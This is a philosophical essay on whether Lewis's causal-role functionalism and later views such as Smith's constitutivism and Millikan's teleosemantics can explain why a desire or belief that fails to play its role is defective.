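Lewis's definition counts both the madman and the Martian as being in pain. A state occupies the role of pain for a population if, with few exceptions, it has the causes and effects of pain whenever a member is in it. Someone is in pain if he is in the state that occupies this role for the population appropriate to him. Suppose that in human beings this state is the firing of certain nerve fibres. The madman is then in pain when his fibres fire, because such firing occupies the role of pain in human beings generally. The Martian is in pain when his feet inflate, because inflated feet occupy that role in Martians.

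Everything now depends on which population is the appropriate one. Eric Schwitzgebel lists Lewis's four criteria in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011). The population might be us, since "pain" is our word. It might be one to which the sufferer belongs, one in which he is not exceptional, or a natural kind such as a species. The characters meet different criteria:

| | The population is us | He belongs to it | He is not exceptional in it | It is a natural kind |
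|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human, among humans | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Madman, among humans | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ordinary Martian, among Martians | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Mad Martian, among Martians | no | yes | no | yes |

Lewis weighs these criteria against one another and does not insist on all four. He admits that they will not settle every hard case.

Lewis extended the idea to beliefs and desires in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983). Karl, his imaginary subject, might desire fame even though nobody who studied Karl alone would think so, because he only has to be in the state that is the desire for fame in people generally. Lewis compares him to a defective Texas Instruments 58C pocket calculator. In 58Cs generally, a certain hardware state is the state of having 6099241494 stored in register 17. A faulty 58C can be in the same hardware state even if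 that state has different effects in it, and Lewis thinks we would be right to say that it has that number in that register.

Lewis's theory allows a desire to lack its typical effects. Suppose a woman has the neural state that causes most people to go to the tap, but it never causes her to go anywhere. Lewis can still say that she wants water and that her desire has no effect.

It is less clear that Lewis can say her desire is failing. The calculator is defective as well as abnormal, but, like Kripke's calculators, it has designers who meant it to work in a certain way. A four-leaf clover is also abnormal, but people are usually pleased to find one, so being abnormal doesn't by itself make something defective.

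### An illness that spreads

One test is to vary the number of abnormal people and see whether the standard changes. Suppose that in a population of 100 people, a neural state, N, plays the role of the desire for water. An illness cuts the link between N and action, so patients who go without water enter N but do nothing to get water. If ten people are ill, N still has its usual effects in the other ninety. This plausibly counts as "few exceptions", so all 100 people can want water, even though ten of them don't act on that desire.

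If the illness spreads to sixty people, N has its usual effects in only forty, so it no longer typically does what a desire for water does. If no other state plays the role, Lewis's definition seems to imply that N is no longer a desire for water in this population, so the patients do not have the desire at all. Yet nothing has changed inside the ten people who fell ill first. A doctor would say that sixty people now have the condition that ten had before. If N ought to have moved the first ten, it is hard to see why fifty more patients would change that.

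Some standards do change with what most people do. If enough speakers pronounce a word in a new way, that pronunciation becomes correct, because people adopt it and expect it of one another. People don't adopt an illness in this way, even if most of them have it.

Lewis can reply that the population includes past and future people as well as the 100 alive now. If 900 healthy people lived before the outbreak, the sixty patients are only 6 per cent of 1,000 people. But suppose the illness is permanent and affects sixty people in each of the next twenty generations of 100. Then 1,260 of 3,000 people will have had it, or 42 per cent, which is too many to count as a few. Whether a patient wants water today would then depend on how many people fall ill long after her death.

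Elliott discusses a similar case in *Of Mice and Madmen*. Lennie, George, Crooks and Slim are the only people who are ever in a certain mental state. One physical state plays that mental state's role in all of them except Slim, who has always been atypical. A scientist then makes a dozen clones of Slim on a remote island. The physical state no longer typically plays the role in this population, so Lennie would lose his mental state because of events he knows nothing about. Elliott concludes that the population should include people in nearby possible worlds, which are ways things could easily have gone, because nobody clones Slim in most of them.

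Lewis also counted people in other possible worlds, but "only to an extent that does not make the actual majority exceptional". Elliott thinks functionalists have reason to drop that restriction. Without it, the sixty patients count as exceptions if the outbreak was a fluke. This is the intuitive answer, but it depends on how unlikely the outbreak was. If the illness had been almost impossible to avoid, the patients would count as typical, though they would be no better off.

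Lewis disliked the fact that his theory made a person's mental states depend on other people. In the postscripts he describes two intuitions that a functionalist cannot fully respect together. One is that a mental state can sometimes fail to play its role, as in the calculator example. The other is that what Karl feels or wants now depends only on how Karl is. Lewis's compromise is that a state can fail entirely to play its role in some people, but such failures "cannot be too common". This is a reasonable condition on what the word "desire" applies to, but it would be a strange condition on what can go wrong, because faults can be common.

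Most people can reason wrongly even when nobody is ill. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels review two well-known experiments in *Delusions and Madmen*. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and asked people to rank statements about her by probability. Most ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller", although the first can't be true unless the second is, and so can't be more probable. Peter Wason showed people four cards, marked A, B, 1 and 2, and asked which they should turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 1 on the other. Most people didn't choose the 2, although an A on its back would break the rule.

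### Six mice and a very large population

Elliott's main objection is that Lewis's definition may not even determine who the exceptions are. He imagines six mice, each with five neurons. The first has five of type a, the second has four of type a and one of type b, and so on down to the sixth, which has five of type b. The three mice with mostly a-type neurons behave one way, and the other three behave another way. A simple mouse psychology contains two mental states, one for each kind of behaviour, and a theorist has to work out which mice are in which state.

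Lewis's definition allows a few exceptions, so the theorist need not sort the mice by the obvious test of whether most of their neurons are of type a. If one exception is few enough, the theorist can move the third mouse into the b group and the sixth into the a group, and each group will still behave as it should with one exception. Sixteen ways of sorting the mice meet the definition, and each mouse switches groups in four of them. The definition therefore does not settle whether the third mouse is a typical member of one group or an odd member of the other.

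Suppose that Lennie is in a physical state that plays the role of some mental state, and George is not. A theorist could define a second physical state that is exactly like the first, except that it leaves out Lennie's particular way of being in the first state and includes George's current condition. Among billions of people, this swap makes no difference to what is typical, so the second state plays the role just as well. Such states look contrived, but Lewis's definition does not exclude them. Elliott argues that by repeating the swap, a theorist could interpret anyone as having any coherent set of beliefs and desires.

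To call the woman in the chair abnormal, we need to know that she wants water and, unlike most people who want it, does not act. But she might instead be a normal person who does not want water. If both descriptions fit the statistics equally well, we cannot even call her failure to move unusual.

Elliott considers two main repairs. First, a theorist could prefer the interpretation with the fewest exceptions. That settles the case of the mice, but it also rules out the madman, because redefining the state to exclude him always reduces the number of exceptions. Second, a theorist could prefer more natural physical states, such as having mostly a-type neurons. That helps if human brains are sufficiently alike, but some are not. After an injury, a brain region that normally processes one sense can take over another, so a preference for natural states might exclude people who can see perfectly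 well. Elliott also suggests in a footnote that a state might need to have the function of producing certain effects. This would replace statistics with function, a notion that Lewis's definition does not use.

He presents all this as a problem of detail and remains sympathetic to Lewis's theory. The preference for natural states seems to me a good repair in ordinary cases, since nobody would seriously propose a brain state defined to include George and leave out Lennie. It lets Lewis use the population to distinguish normal from abnormal, but the illness and the experiments on reasoning show that this is different from distinguishing right from wrong.

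### A modicum of rationality

Lewis's other resource is more promising because it does not depend on counting people. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about Karl could work out what Karl believes and wants. Part of his answer was that Karl's beliefs and desires should provide good reasons for his behaviour. Another part, his Principle of Charity, was that the interpreter should represent Karl as "believing what he ought to believe, and desiring what he ought to desire".

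This puts the word "ought" in the theory, but only by assuming the standard that needs explaining. Lewis then suggested a version of the principle without the word. Karl's beliefs should come from his evidence by roughly the same method as ours do, and his desires from roughly the same basic values. This version makes Karl resemble us, but it leaves open whether he or we believe as we ought.

The paper is not the best guide to Lewis's considered view. It began as a response to the philosopher Donald Davidson, as Stalnaker notes in *Lewis on Intentionality*. Lewis came to think it too behaviouristic and too focused on the individual, according to Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023). His later view applied the demand for rationality to the role a state typically plays in people generally.

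Lewis gave a simplified version of this role in terms of probabilities. Let P(w) be how likely a person considers each possible world w, and let U(w) be how desirable she considers it. The strength of her desire for a proposition p is the average desirability of the worlds in which p is true, weighted by how likely they are if p is true:

V(p) = Σ P(w | p) × U(w)

When she receives evidence e, her probabilities change from P(w) to P(w | e). A physical state can count as the beliefs and desires that P and U describe only if, whatever evidence people receive, it typically leads them to do one of the things with the highest V given that evidence.

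Suppose the thirsty woman is 90 per cent confident that the tap works. She values a drink at 10, the effort of getting up at −1 and staying put at 0. Getting up is then worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8, so a person with these attitudes will typically get up. If a notice about the water supply lowers her confidence to 5 per cent, getting up is worth 0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.5, and she will typically stay. The formula connects her beliefs and desires to what she does, and it contains no "ought".

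Several interpretations may fit the same behaviour, so Lewis added limits on what people can sensibly be said to believe and want. A basic craving for a saucer of mud, for example, would be unintelligible. He also knew that nobody reasons exactly as the formula requires. In *Reduction of Mind*, he described commonsense psychology as a theory of near-enough rationality, on which people have only "a modicum of rationality".

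Smithies and colleagues reconstruct his reasoning as an argument with five premises, L1 to L5, and three conclusions, C1 to C3.

- L1. The causal role that a theory assigns to a theoretical term defines that term.
- L2. So it is true by definition that if the thing exists, it plays that role.
- L3. Everyone has an implicit knowledge of commonsense psychology and uses it to predict and explain behaviour.
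- L4. "Belief" and the other words for mental states are theoretical terms of commonsense psychology.
- C1. So the causal roles in commonsense psychology define these words.
- C2. So it is true by definition that if anyone has beliefs, they play the role of belief.
- L5. The role of belief is such that anyone who has beliefs is at least minimally rational.
- C3. So it is true by definition that anyone who has beliefs is at least minimally rational.

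Lewis later applied the conclusion to communities, so that a few individuals could be wholly irrational as long as most were not.

If the argument is sound, rationality is part of what it is to have beliefs. But C3 implies only that believers do conform to the norms of rationality to some extent, not that they ought to. It is also true by definition that bachelors are unmarried, but it doesn't follow that a bachelor ought to stay unmarried, since if he marries he merely stops being a bachelor.

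C3 also covers the wrong cases. A creature below the minimum has no beliefs, so it is not an irrational believer, while a person above the minimum satisfies C3 however many mistakes she makes. The woman who stays in her chair is presumably rational most of the time, so one lapse leaves her well above the minimum. Criticism of her has to rest on a more demanding standard, and C3 does not imply that she ought to meet one.

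### Communities of mad believers

Smithies, Lennon and Samuels think that C3 is false. They accept that anyone who has beliefs ought to hold them rationally, and suspect that this is a conceptual truth. But they deny that believers must in fact be rational to any degree.

They do not think that ordinary human error refutes Lewis. The experiments on reasoning show systematic mistakes, but people reason well in many other situations, and Lewis required only a modicum of rationality. People with Capgras delusion, who say that an impostor has replaced a spouse or relative, do not clearly fall below that minimum either, since some become hostile to the supposed impostor and some cite evidence.

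Capgras patients vary, and some seem wholly unmoved by what they say and live contentedly with the "impostor". Smithies and colleagues think that even these patients believe the delusion, because they assert it sincerely, and sincere assertion expresses a feeling of conviction. They then imagine a patient with "super-Capgras delusion", who is disposed to feel utterly convinced that his wife is an impostor. His conviction has no intelligible basis in evidence and no rational effect on what he thinks, does or says, but they think he still believes it. If one belief can be like this, they argue, so can all of a person's beliefs, and if one person can be like this, so can everyone in his community. The limiting case is a mad Martian who is the only member of his kind. His feelings resemble ours, but his physical states and their causal roles do not.

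Lewis can't allow that such a community has beliefs, because in his theory the madman has his mental states only because more typical members of his kind exist. Smithies and colleagues conclude that L4 is false. In their view, people understand what belief is partly through introspection, by knowing what conviction feels like, and this understanding does not come from a theory about causes and effects.

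The argument's weak point is the step to super-Capgras delusion. Real patients' sincere assertions were the reason for thinking that they believe their delusions, but the imaginary patient's conviction no longer causes assertions in any rational way. Only the feeling of conviction remains, and Lewis would deny that a feeling can be separated from its causal role in this way. In his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), he says that part of the role of pain is to make people judge that they are in pain and to let them recognize it when it returns. The same seems true of conviction. If the patient's conviction has no effects at all, it cannot be what leads him to think that he is convinced. Readers who find the mad community easy to imagine will not accept this reply, but the argument probably cannot persuade anyone who does not find it easy to imagine.

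The mad community is still useful to someone who accepts Lewis's account of belief. In this example, the illness that spread from ten people to sixty has spread to everyone. Smithies and colleagues can say that every member reasons badly and ought to reason better, because on their view the "ought" does not depend on how many people conform. Lewis has to say that the community contains no believers to criticise. His theory therefore requires widespread conformity for anyone to have beliefs, but it does not explain why a believer who fails to conform has done anything wrong.

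### Can a causal pattern capture an ideal?

John McDowell argued in *Functionalism and Anomalous Monism* (1985) that no causal theory could explain this. His objection builds on Davidson's *Mental Events* (1970). Davidson thought that every mental event is a physical event, but that no strict laws connect the mental and the physical. When we work out what someone believes and wants, we adjust each part of the interpretation so that the person seems reasonably consistent and sensible overall. Physicists don't have to interpret what they study as sensible, so Davidson thought that mental and physical descriptions of a person must meet different standards.

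McDowell distinguishes two ways of making something intelligible. One is to show that it is an instance of what tends to happen, as when someone explains a flood by heavy rain. The other is to show that it is as it rationally ought to be, or close to it. He thinks explanations that cite beliefs and desires are of the second kind. If someone says that the woman went to the kitchen because she wanted water, we see the point of her going. On McDowell's view, a functionalist who replaces this explanation with a pattern of causes and effects leaves out what made her action intelligible.

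Functionalists also have to decide which pattern to use. If they describe how people actually think, the pattern will include the mistakes about Linda and the cards. If they leave the mistakes out, they need a way to identify them. Smithies and colleagues raise a similar point about the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's claim that beliefs must be sensitive to evidence. A crazy causal connection with evidence isn't enough, and they think that specifying the right connections requires normative assumptions.

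Lewis's best reply is that he can describe ideal rationality without endorsing it. In a 1993 letter that Elliott quotes, he says that commonsense psychology first introduces a "(descriptive!)" distinction between the more and the less rational, and then predicts a modicum of rationality. Probability theory illustrates this. Someone who thinks Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller has broken a rule of probability, and we can verify this without knowing whether anyone ought to follow the rule. A functionalist can therefore define a perfectly coherent thinker, who may never have existed, and measure how far real people fall short. This answers the charge that a causal theory can only describe what people usually do. It also avoids circularity, because the definition does not use the word "ought".

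But a psychologist can also measure people against other patterns, just as she could use the theory on which thirst stops moving people at five in the afternoon. She could define a perfect victim of the gambler's fallacy, who always expects red after a long run of black, although earlier spins don't affect the next one. A gambler who ignores the run would score low, but nobody would conclude that he is doing badly. So a descriptive ideal gives Lewis a scale, but it does not explain why a low score is a fault. McDowell seems to be right about that, even if he is wrong that causal theorists cannot describe the ideal.

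Lewis may not have wanted his theory of mind to explain evaluative standards. In a 1981 letter, he said that decision theory describes one aspect of what an ideally rational agent would do, and that he would play down its use as advice. In a 1968 letter, he called the probabilistic theory a good reconstruction of standards of rationality "we would like to live up to", which suggests that the ideal might get its authority from our wanting to meet it. If people want to reason well, someone who reasons badly fails to do something she wants to do, and Lewis's theory does explain wanting.

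## Can standards be derived from what it is to value something, or to be an agent?

Lewis's remark that we would like to live up to standards of rationality suggests that standards might get their authority from what we want. Perhaps a thing is good because people want it, or would want it if they thought about it properly. Causal-role theories explain wanting, so they might also explain goodness if it can be defined in terms of wanting. Lewis proposed such a definition, and Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit extended his method to moral words. Michael Smith has tried to derive standards from what it is to be an agent.

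### Wanting to want

Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) starts by roughly defining values as exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. Lewis then has to say what valuing is, what sort of thing people can value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the definition holds necessarily.

Lewis identifies valuing something with desiring to desire it, not simply desiring it, because an addict may crave a drug and wish to be free of the craving. On his view, such an addict desires the drug but does not value it. Something is a value if people would value it under ideal conditions, that is, if they imagined it as fully and vividly as possible. So friendship is a value if people who fully imagined it would want to want it. This definition uses only psychological terms and doesn't need the word "ought", so if causal roles define desire, they also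 help to define value.

The definition leaves room for failure, since people can want things that are not values, and can even value things they would stop valuing on closer acquaintance. It also doesn't assume the standard it is meant to explain, because Lewis defines "ideal" in terms of imagination.

Suppose people would value being moved by their strongest desires if they fully imagined it. Then being moved in this way is a value, and the thirsty woman who stays in her chair falls short of it. But this verdict comes from what people value, not from her thirst. If people valued a loud heartbeat, a quiet heart would fall short of a value in the same way, even though nothing would be medically wrong with it.

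Lewis accepted that his theory does not give values every feature people expect them to have. We might have been disposed to value other things, and many people feel that real values could not depend on such an accident. He concluded that, strictly speaking, nothing perfectly deserves the name "value", though loosely speaking the things that meet his definition deserve it well enough. Smith (1989), writing in the same symposium, wanted a theory of rightness and thought it should draw on a theory of value like Lewis's. But he had reservations about the kind of link between moral judgement and motivation that Lewis's theory implies.

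### Giving "ought" a role of its own

In the 1990s Jackson and Pettit applied Lewis's method for defining theoretical terms directly to words such as "right", "good" and "ought". They called the result moral functionalism. Its platitudes are of three sorts. Some classify acts described in ordinary, non-moral terms as right or wrong, some connect moral words with one another, and some connect moral judgements with motivation. A toy version needs only one of each:

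1. Killing someone for money is wrong.
2. If an act is wrong, a person ought not to do it.
3. A person who judges that an act is wrong tends to be less inclined to do it.

As before, the theorist replaces "wrong" and "ought" with variables and defines the two words together, as names for whatever satisfies the clauses. Three clauses are far too few for this, but ordinary moral opinion contains many more. Some of these conflict, so Jackson and Pettit appeal to mature folk morality, the opinions people would reach after thorough criticism and debate.

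The roles in this theory aren't all causal. Clause 2 says that two features of an act go together, without implying that one produces the other. So moral functionalism uses Lewis's way of defining words but drops his assumption that the definitions rely only on typical causes and effects.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith doubted that the method would work, because once a theorist has removed all the moral words at once, the remaining pattern may contain too little information to tell one moral property from another. For example, a theory containing only the claims that right acts are never wrong and wrong acts are never right would not settle which property was which. Clauses 1 and 3 help, but for the method to work, the full list of platitudes would have to leave exactly one candidate for every moral word.

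If it does, a defender of Lewis could add another platitude, that someone who wants a thing more than anything else and knows how to get it ought, other things being equal, to get it. The enlarged theory may well imply that the thirsty woman ought to have walked to the tap. A critic could then no longer say that Lewis's method never leads to a conclusion about what someone ought to do.

Even so, the enlarged theory doesn't answer the critic's argument, which was about the causal role of desire. That role hasn't changed, and the new conclusion depends on a new platitude about "ought". A definition of "heirloom" lets us sort clocks into heirlooms and other clocks, but being an heirloom is no part of what makes something a clock. Similarly, a separately defined "ought" may apply to what people do with their desires without being part of the nature of desire. The enlarged theory will satisfy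 a philosopher who only wanted evaluative facts to fit into a world of causes, but not one who hoped the nature of desire would explain why the woman's inaction is a failure.

### Why Smith stopped relying on commonsense

Smith's 1994 theory also began with common sense. On this theory, a state of affairs is desirable if people would want it for its own sake once their desires were immune to reasoned criticism. Such desires would be general and form a coherent, unified set. Two people might still have coherent desires for quite different things, so Smith added that everyone whose desires were immune to reasoned criticism would have to converge on the same ones.

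In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) explains why he now thinks the argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who weigh each other's premises and revise their own views until each has a coherent set. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, who thinks morality consists of principles people could justify to one another. We would already have to know what is desirable to say which of them reasons ideally, but the appeal to ideal reasoners was supposed to be how we found that out. Mature folk morality seems to face the same difficulty, because even thorough debate might not change Shinger's or Shcanlon's view.

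Smith also thinks his old question was too narrow. He had asked what ordinary people take the moral features of the world to be, and whether the world has them. But people's moral thinking may be more diverse than he imagined. He now asks which moral concepts are available to anyone who can grasp the basic structure of the world, whatever concepts ordinary people use.

Smith starts with a variation on Descartes's argument. Someone wants to find out whether she can know anything by reflection alone. She believes she can find out by attending to the question, so she does, and discovers that she knows she exists. She made this discovery by acting on a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, so she also knows that she is an agent in a world of causes. Smith concludes that agents belong to the basic structure of the world, or at least that nobody capable of thought can coherently deny it.

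With this change, Smith no longer has to rely on moral platitudes. But it doesn't yet supply a standard, since it involves only a desire and a belief that cause a mental act, and Lewis could describe these in his own terms. The standard has to come from what Smith goes on to say about agents.

### From agents to ideal agents

Smith has published several versions of the derivation. Its main steps are these.

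1. Agents have beliefs about means and desires for things for their own sake, which combine to produce action.
2. The kind "agent" sets a standard for being a good agent.
3. The best agents know their world and realise their desires in it, and they do both robustly.
4. Nobody can do both robustly without having certain desires.
5. So every ideal agent wants everyone to have the capacities of an agent, and wants not to interfere with anyone's use of them. Smith calls these the desires to help and not to interfere.
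6. What is desirable for any agent is what her ideal counterpart would want. So every agent has a reason to help and not to interfere.

The second step uses Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea, from *Normativity* (2008), of a goodness-fixing kind, which is a kind whose nature sets the standard for being a good member of it. Smith's *A constitutivist theory of reasons* (2013) repeats her examples. A toaster is a device for warming and browning bread, so a good toaster does this without burning it. Burglars make their living by breaking into buildings and stealing things, so a good burglar does this reliably and escapes. Pebbles, smudges and clouds are not goodness-fixing kinds, because no pebble is better than another at being a pebble. In 2024 Smith added the parasite, which gets its food from a host at the host's expense. We can rank parasites by how well they do this without morally approving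 of them.

According to Smith, agents are also such a kind. He counts infants, magpies, great white sharks and perhaps some insects as agents, since desires and beliefs about means explain their behaviour. Only agents who can understand that they are open to criticism also have normative reasons.

In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) describes the ideal agents at the top of the ranking. They can know whatever is knowable about the world, no matter what it is like, and can realise their desires, whatever those are for, as far as they are realisable. They are also robust, meaning they would still do well in a range of slightly less favourable circumstances.

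The fourth step is an argument against followers of Hume, who held that reason cannot criticise what people want for its own sake. On their view, an ideal agent may want anything. But suppose a woman wants to believe that her brother is innocent. If she is ideal at realising her desires, she will believe it whether or not it is true, but if she is ideal at knowing the world, she will believe it only if it is true. In the 2013 paper, Smith says that this conflict disappears if she also has a stronger desire not to interfere with her own pursuit of knowledge.

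A similar problem arises over time. Suppose the thirsty woman reaches the tap this evening only because last night she happened not to feel like locking the kitchen and throwing away the key. Her success is fragile because it depended on a whim. It would have been more robust if she had wanted, for its own sake, to leave her later self able to act.

Other people can also stop an agent from getting what he wants. A Humean might imagine an ideal agent whose neighbours happen to want compatible things, are too weak to stop him, or live out of reach. Smith replies that such an agent would fail in nearby circumstances where he was less lucky. He therefore places ideal agents among other ideal agents, all of whom want to help and not to interfere. If one of these desires lapses, self-control can restore it, and this doesn't require a mysterious faculty of will. Smith's example is a man who pinches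 himself whenever he is about to act against his better judgement, so that the pain makes him follow it.

The last step treats the ideal counterpart as an adviser, not as a model to copy. Suppose a man can resist a chocolate and eat an apple only by causing himself great pain. His ideal counterpart would choose the apple for himself, but might still want the man to eat the chocolate. Jackson gives a harder case in a reply to Smith's original theory, published alongside Smith's 2024 paper. A doctor can choose between three drugs. She knows that either A or C would cure her patient and that the other would kill him, but she can't tell which. Drug B would very probably cure him in part. In fact, A is the cure. Someone with all the relevant facts would want her to give A, but Jackson thinks she ought to give B, because it is wrong to gamble with a patient's life even if the gamble succeeds. A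 reply can be built from the 2025 paper, in which ideal agents have plans for every contingency, including knowing less than they do. A sensible plan for a doctor who can't tell the drugs apart is to give B.

If the derivation works, the woman in the chair is a worse agent to the extent that she has a capacity to realise her desires and fails to exercise it. This would be true however many other people stayed in their chairs, a result that Lewis's appeal to populations could not secure. The theory also gives desires a standard of their own. A desire for something for its own sake is correct if the thing is desirable, just as a belief is correct if it is true.

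### A power or a purpose?

"The capacity to realise desires" may refer to a causal power, meaning that the agent's beliefs and desires would bring about what she wants in a wide range of circumstances. Or it may refer to a teleological function, meaning that realising desires is what an agent, or the part of her that controls action, is for. Lewis can easily accept that agents have the causal power, but his theory contains nothing like a teleological function.

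The second step of the derivation does not work if it is read as a claim about powers, because a ranking by power is not a ranking from good to bad unless something further is added. We can rank agents by how much they can do and how hard they are to stop. But we can also rank rivers by how much of their banks they wear away in drought and flood, and the river that wears away the most is not better at being a river. Clouds differ in how much rain they can produce, yet Thomson puts them among the kinds that fix no standard.

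Thomson's positive examples all involve a purpose. Manufacturers design toasters to brown bread, burglars mean to get away with the goods, and the rules of tennis define winning. The parasite looks most like a case of mere power, but we think of a tapeworm's hooks and suckers as being for holding on to the host, which may be why it seems natural to rank parasites as better or worse. By contrast, nobody thinks slow rust is poor rust, even though rust also spreads at the expense of the iron underneath it.

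Smith could reply that agents supply the further ingredient themselves. Unlike rivers, agents want things, so an agent who doesn't get what she wants has fallen short by her own standard. That is true, and a causal-role theorist can agree, but Smith needs a different standard. Suppose a man wants above all to spend his last years in placid confusion, and takes a drug that has this effect. He gets exactly what he wanted, but by the standard in Smith's 2013 paper he is less than ideal, because he did not want to keep the capacities of an agent. That standard can't have come from his desires, since he falls short of it by having them.

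Smith's wording suggests both readings. Kathryn Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* (2019), reports that he gives agents the function of realising desires. She also quotes his description of agents as "a functional kind", defined by having and exercising two capacities "to some degree or other". The word "function" suggests a purpose, but the definition mentions only capacities. Velleman found the same double meaning in functionalist psychology.

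The 2024 paper does not settle whether an agent's capacities are for something or are merely powers. By its criterion, one theory of the ideal agent is better than another, other things being equal, if its ideal agents use their capacities more robustly. This test is reasonable if the capacities are for something, but if they are merely powers, greater robustness just makes them harder to stop, as with a flood or an epidemic.

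### The missile that should not last

Smith defends a form of constitutivism, the view that some standards or reasons follow from what it is to be an agent or an action. In *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, Bukoski (2016) questions Smith's requirement that good agents preserve their capacities. A good missile destroys itself to hit its target, and Bukoski asks why agents should be different. Bukoski suspects that Smith has simply chosen the picture of agency that best suits deriving moral requirements.

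Lindeman replies that the missile and the agent have different sorts of function. Even a missile's guidance system has to last until the missile reaches its target. In general, she argues, a capacity should last until it has finished contributing to its function. So if a function can never be finished, the capacities that serve it should never give out.

Lindeman takes the idea of an activity that cannot be finished from the philosopher Kieran Setiya. He calls telling a joke a telic activity because it aims at an end point. Spending time with friends is atelic, because people can stop doing it but never complete it. Lindeman argues that realising one's desires is atelic too. Someone who wanted a peach is done once she has eaten it, but most of the things people want for their own sake are like caring for their families or staying healthy, which nobody finishes and crosses off a list. We can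 ask how close a stray missile came to its target, but when someone dies, it makes no sense to ask how close she was to completing the realisation of her desires.

This is a good answer to Bukoski if agency has a purpose. Without that assumption it fails, because a process can be endless even if nothing requires it to continue. A river's erosion of its banks has no end point, but a river that drops enough silt to block its own channel is not a bad river. Lindeman's principle that a capacity ought to last until its work is done makes sense only for capacities that have work to do. Her reply therefore assumes that agency has a teleological function, and she acknowledges that she has given no argument that agents have the function of realising desires.

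Even with a purpose in place, the step from one's future self to other people needs support. Smith (2013) points out that a person directly controls only her present beliefs and desires. She has no direct control over her later ones or other people's, so he thinks it would be arbitrary to want to protect only her own. Bukoski objects that one's future self also differs from a stranger in obvious ways, and that Smith has not shown these differences to be irrelevant.

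Lindeman thinks Smith can do without the comparison, because people depend on one another and an agent can't foresee whose help she will need. A robust agent has to be ready for every possibility, however unlikely, so she should want everyone to keep their capacities. But an agent can't foresee who will attack her either. If remote possibilities count, she also has a motive for keeping potential enemies weak. Lindeman raises a version of this worry in a note, that help may strengthen people who later do harm, and tentatively suggests how Smith might answer it. Smith's requirement that ideal agents live among other ideal agents removes the danger, but it does so by stipulating that everyone else already has the desires in question.

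### Two ideals, and a rabbit

Bukoski also thinks Smith uses "ideal agent" in two senses. It can mean an excellent example of an agent, or a fully rational version of a particular person. The rational version's wishes for the actual person determine what that person has reason to do. Showing that excellent agents want to help does not show that fully rational versions of people do.

Lindeman tries to connect the two. Smith requires the fully rational version of a person to have all the relevant information because, without it, she could form true beliefs about what is desirable only by luck. Lindeman argues that she would also be relying on luck if she had no desire to protect her own capacities, because she might at any time damage her ability to form true beliefs. So she must have that desire too. The argument is plausible for the desire to protect one's own thinking. It is harder to see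 why someone who didn't care about the capacities of distant strangers would be a less reliable judge of what is desirable.

David Enoch's chapter on Smith, *Constitutivism: On Rabbits, Hats, and Holy Grails*, accepts that Smith's version has distinctive features but argues that it is still open to the "shmagency" objection: why should anyone care about being an agent rather than something slightly different? Lindeman quotes a passage from the manuscript in which Enoch says that someone who wonders why we should care about the function of agency should not be satisfied with the answer that this is what "reason" means. Lindeman replies that Smith doesn't need to show that we must care about this function, only that it explains reasons everyone has.

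The rabbits in Enoch's title recall a remark by Eric Wiland, quoted in Smith's *The Magic of Constitutivism* (2015). Wiland says that people who derive reasons from agency may remind us of conjurors and so make us suspect a trick. That suspicion is justified if Smith uses "capacity" to mean a power when he says what agents are and a purpose when he ranks them.

### Where agents might get a function

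Lindeman (2017) had earlier proposed a source for the purpose that Smith needs. In *Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds*, Lindeman asks how the nature of a kind could set a standard that some of its members fail to meet. If meeting a standard is what makes something a member of a kind, there can be no bad members. In Peter Railton's example, a sample of metal with atomic number 82 is not gold at all, so it cannot be defective gold.

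Many constitutivists reply that members need to meet the standard only to some minimum degree. Christine Korsgaard says that a house with more and more cracks becomes a worse house until it crumbles and is no longer a house. Lindeman answers that it stops being a house because it crumbles, and its badness only causes the crumbling. She imagines a very bad house that is about to become too bad to count as a house under the supposed minimum, when a passing witch summons a wind that holds it up. However bad the house now is, it is still standing and still seems to be a house. Marriage is an even clearer case, because there are better and worse spouses, but nobody becomes divorced simply by being a bad enough one.

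Her deeper complaint is that a minimum makes a standard stop applying to something just when it fails the standard most seriously. Lewis's modicum of rationality does this, and Smith's definition seems to as well, if agents are whatever has the two capacities to some degree. Someone who lost both capacities would not be a failed agent, because they would not be an agent at all, just as a heart in ventricular fibrillation has no function on Cummins's definition.

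Lindeman recommends that constitutivists look to history instead. She follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that a diseased heart is still a heart because of what its ancestors did, while a water pump is not a heart even if it could move blood. On this view, a thing can belong to a kind and be subject to its standard even if it performs badly or not at all. The history need not be biological. For example, builders choose the form of a house so that it will shelter people, and a wedding makes someone a spouse.

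If agents have a function of this sort, Smith's ranking could be a genuine ranking from good to bad. But then their history would determine their function, which might not be to realise desires whatever their content. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a bear, because her barbed sting stays in its skin and tears loose from her body. If bees are among the insects Smith is willing to count as agents, natural selection has favoured some agents that destroy themselves to defend the hive, and a good agent of that kind may be more like Bukoski's missile than like Smith's ideal.

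## What follows if a desire is designed or selected to do something?

Lindeman proposed that agents get a function from their history. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau apply this idea to desires themselves. On their view, a desire that p is a state whose teleological function is to bring it about that p. A desire for water has the function of getting water, as a heart has the function of pumping blood, and it can fail at this whether or not anybody values its success.

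Millikan (2021), in *Explanation in Biopsychology*, compares desires to blueprints. A blueprint represents a house so that someone will build it. Similarly, a desire's function is to bring about the state of affairs it represents. *Norms of Intentionality* uses the same comparison to explain how desires differ from beliefs. Suppose Joe draws a map of Eugene, Oregon, from memory, while José, a city planner, draws a plan for the city's future. By coincidence the drawings are identical, and both differ from the city in a few streets. Joe's map is wrong about those streets but José's plan is not, because a map is supposed to match the city, whereas the city is supposed to match the plan. If a belief has a purpose like the map's and a desire has one like the plan's, that would explain their different directions of fit.

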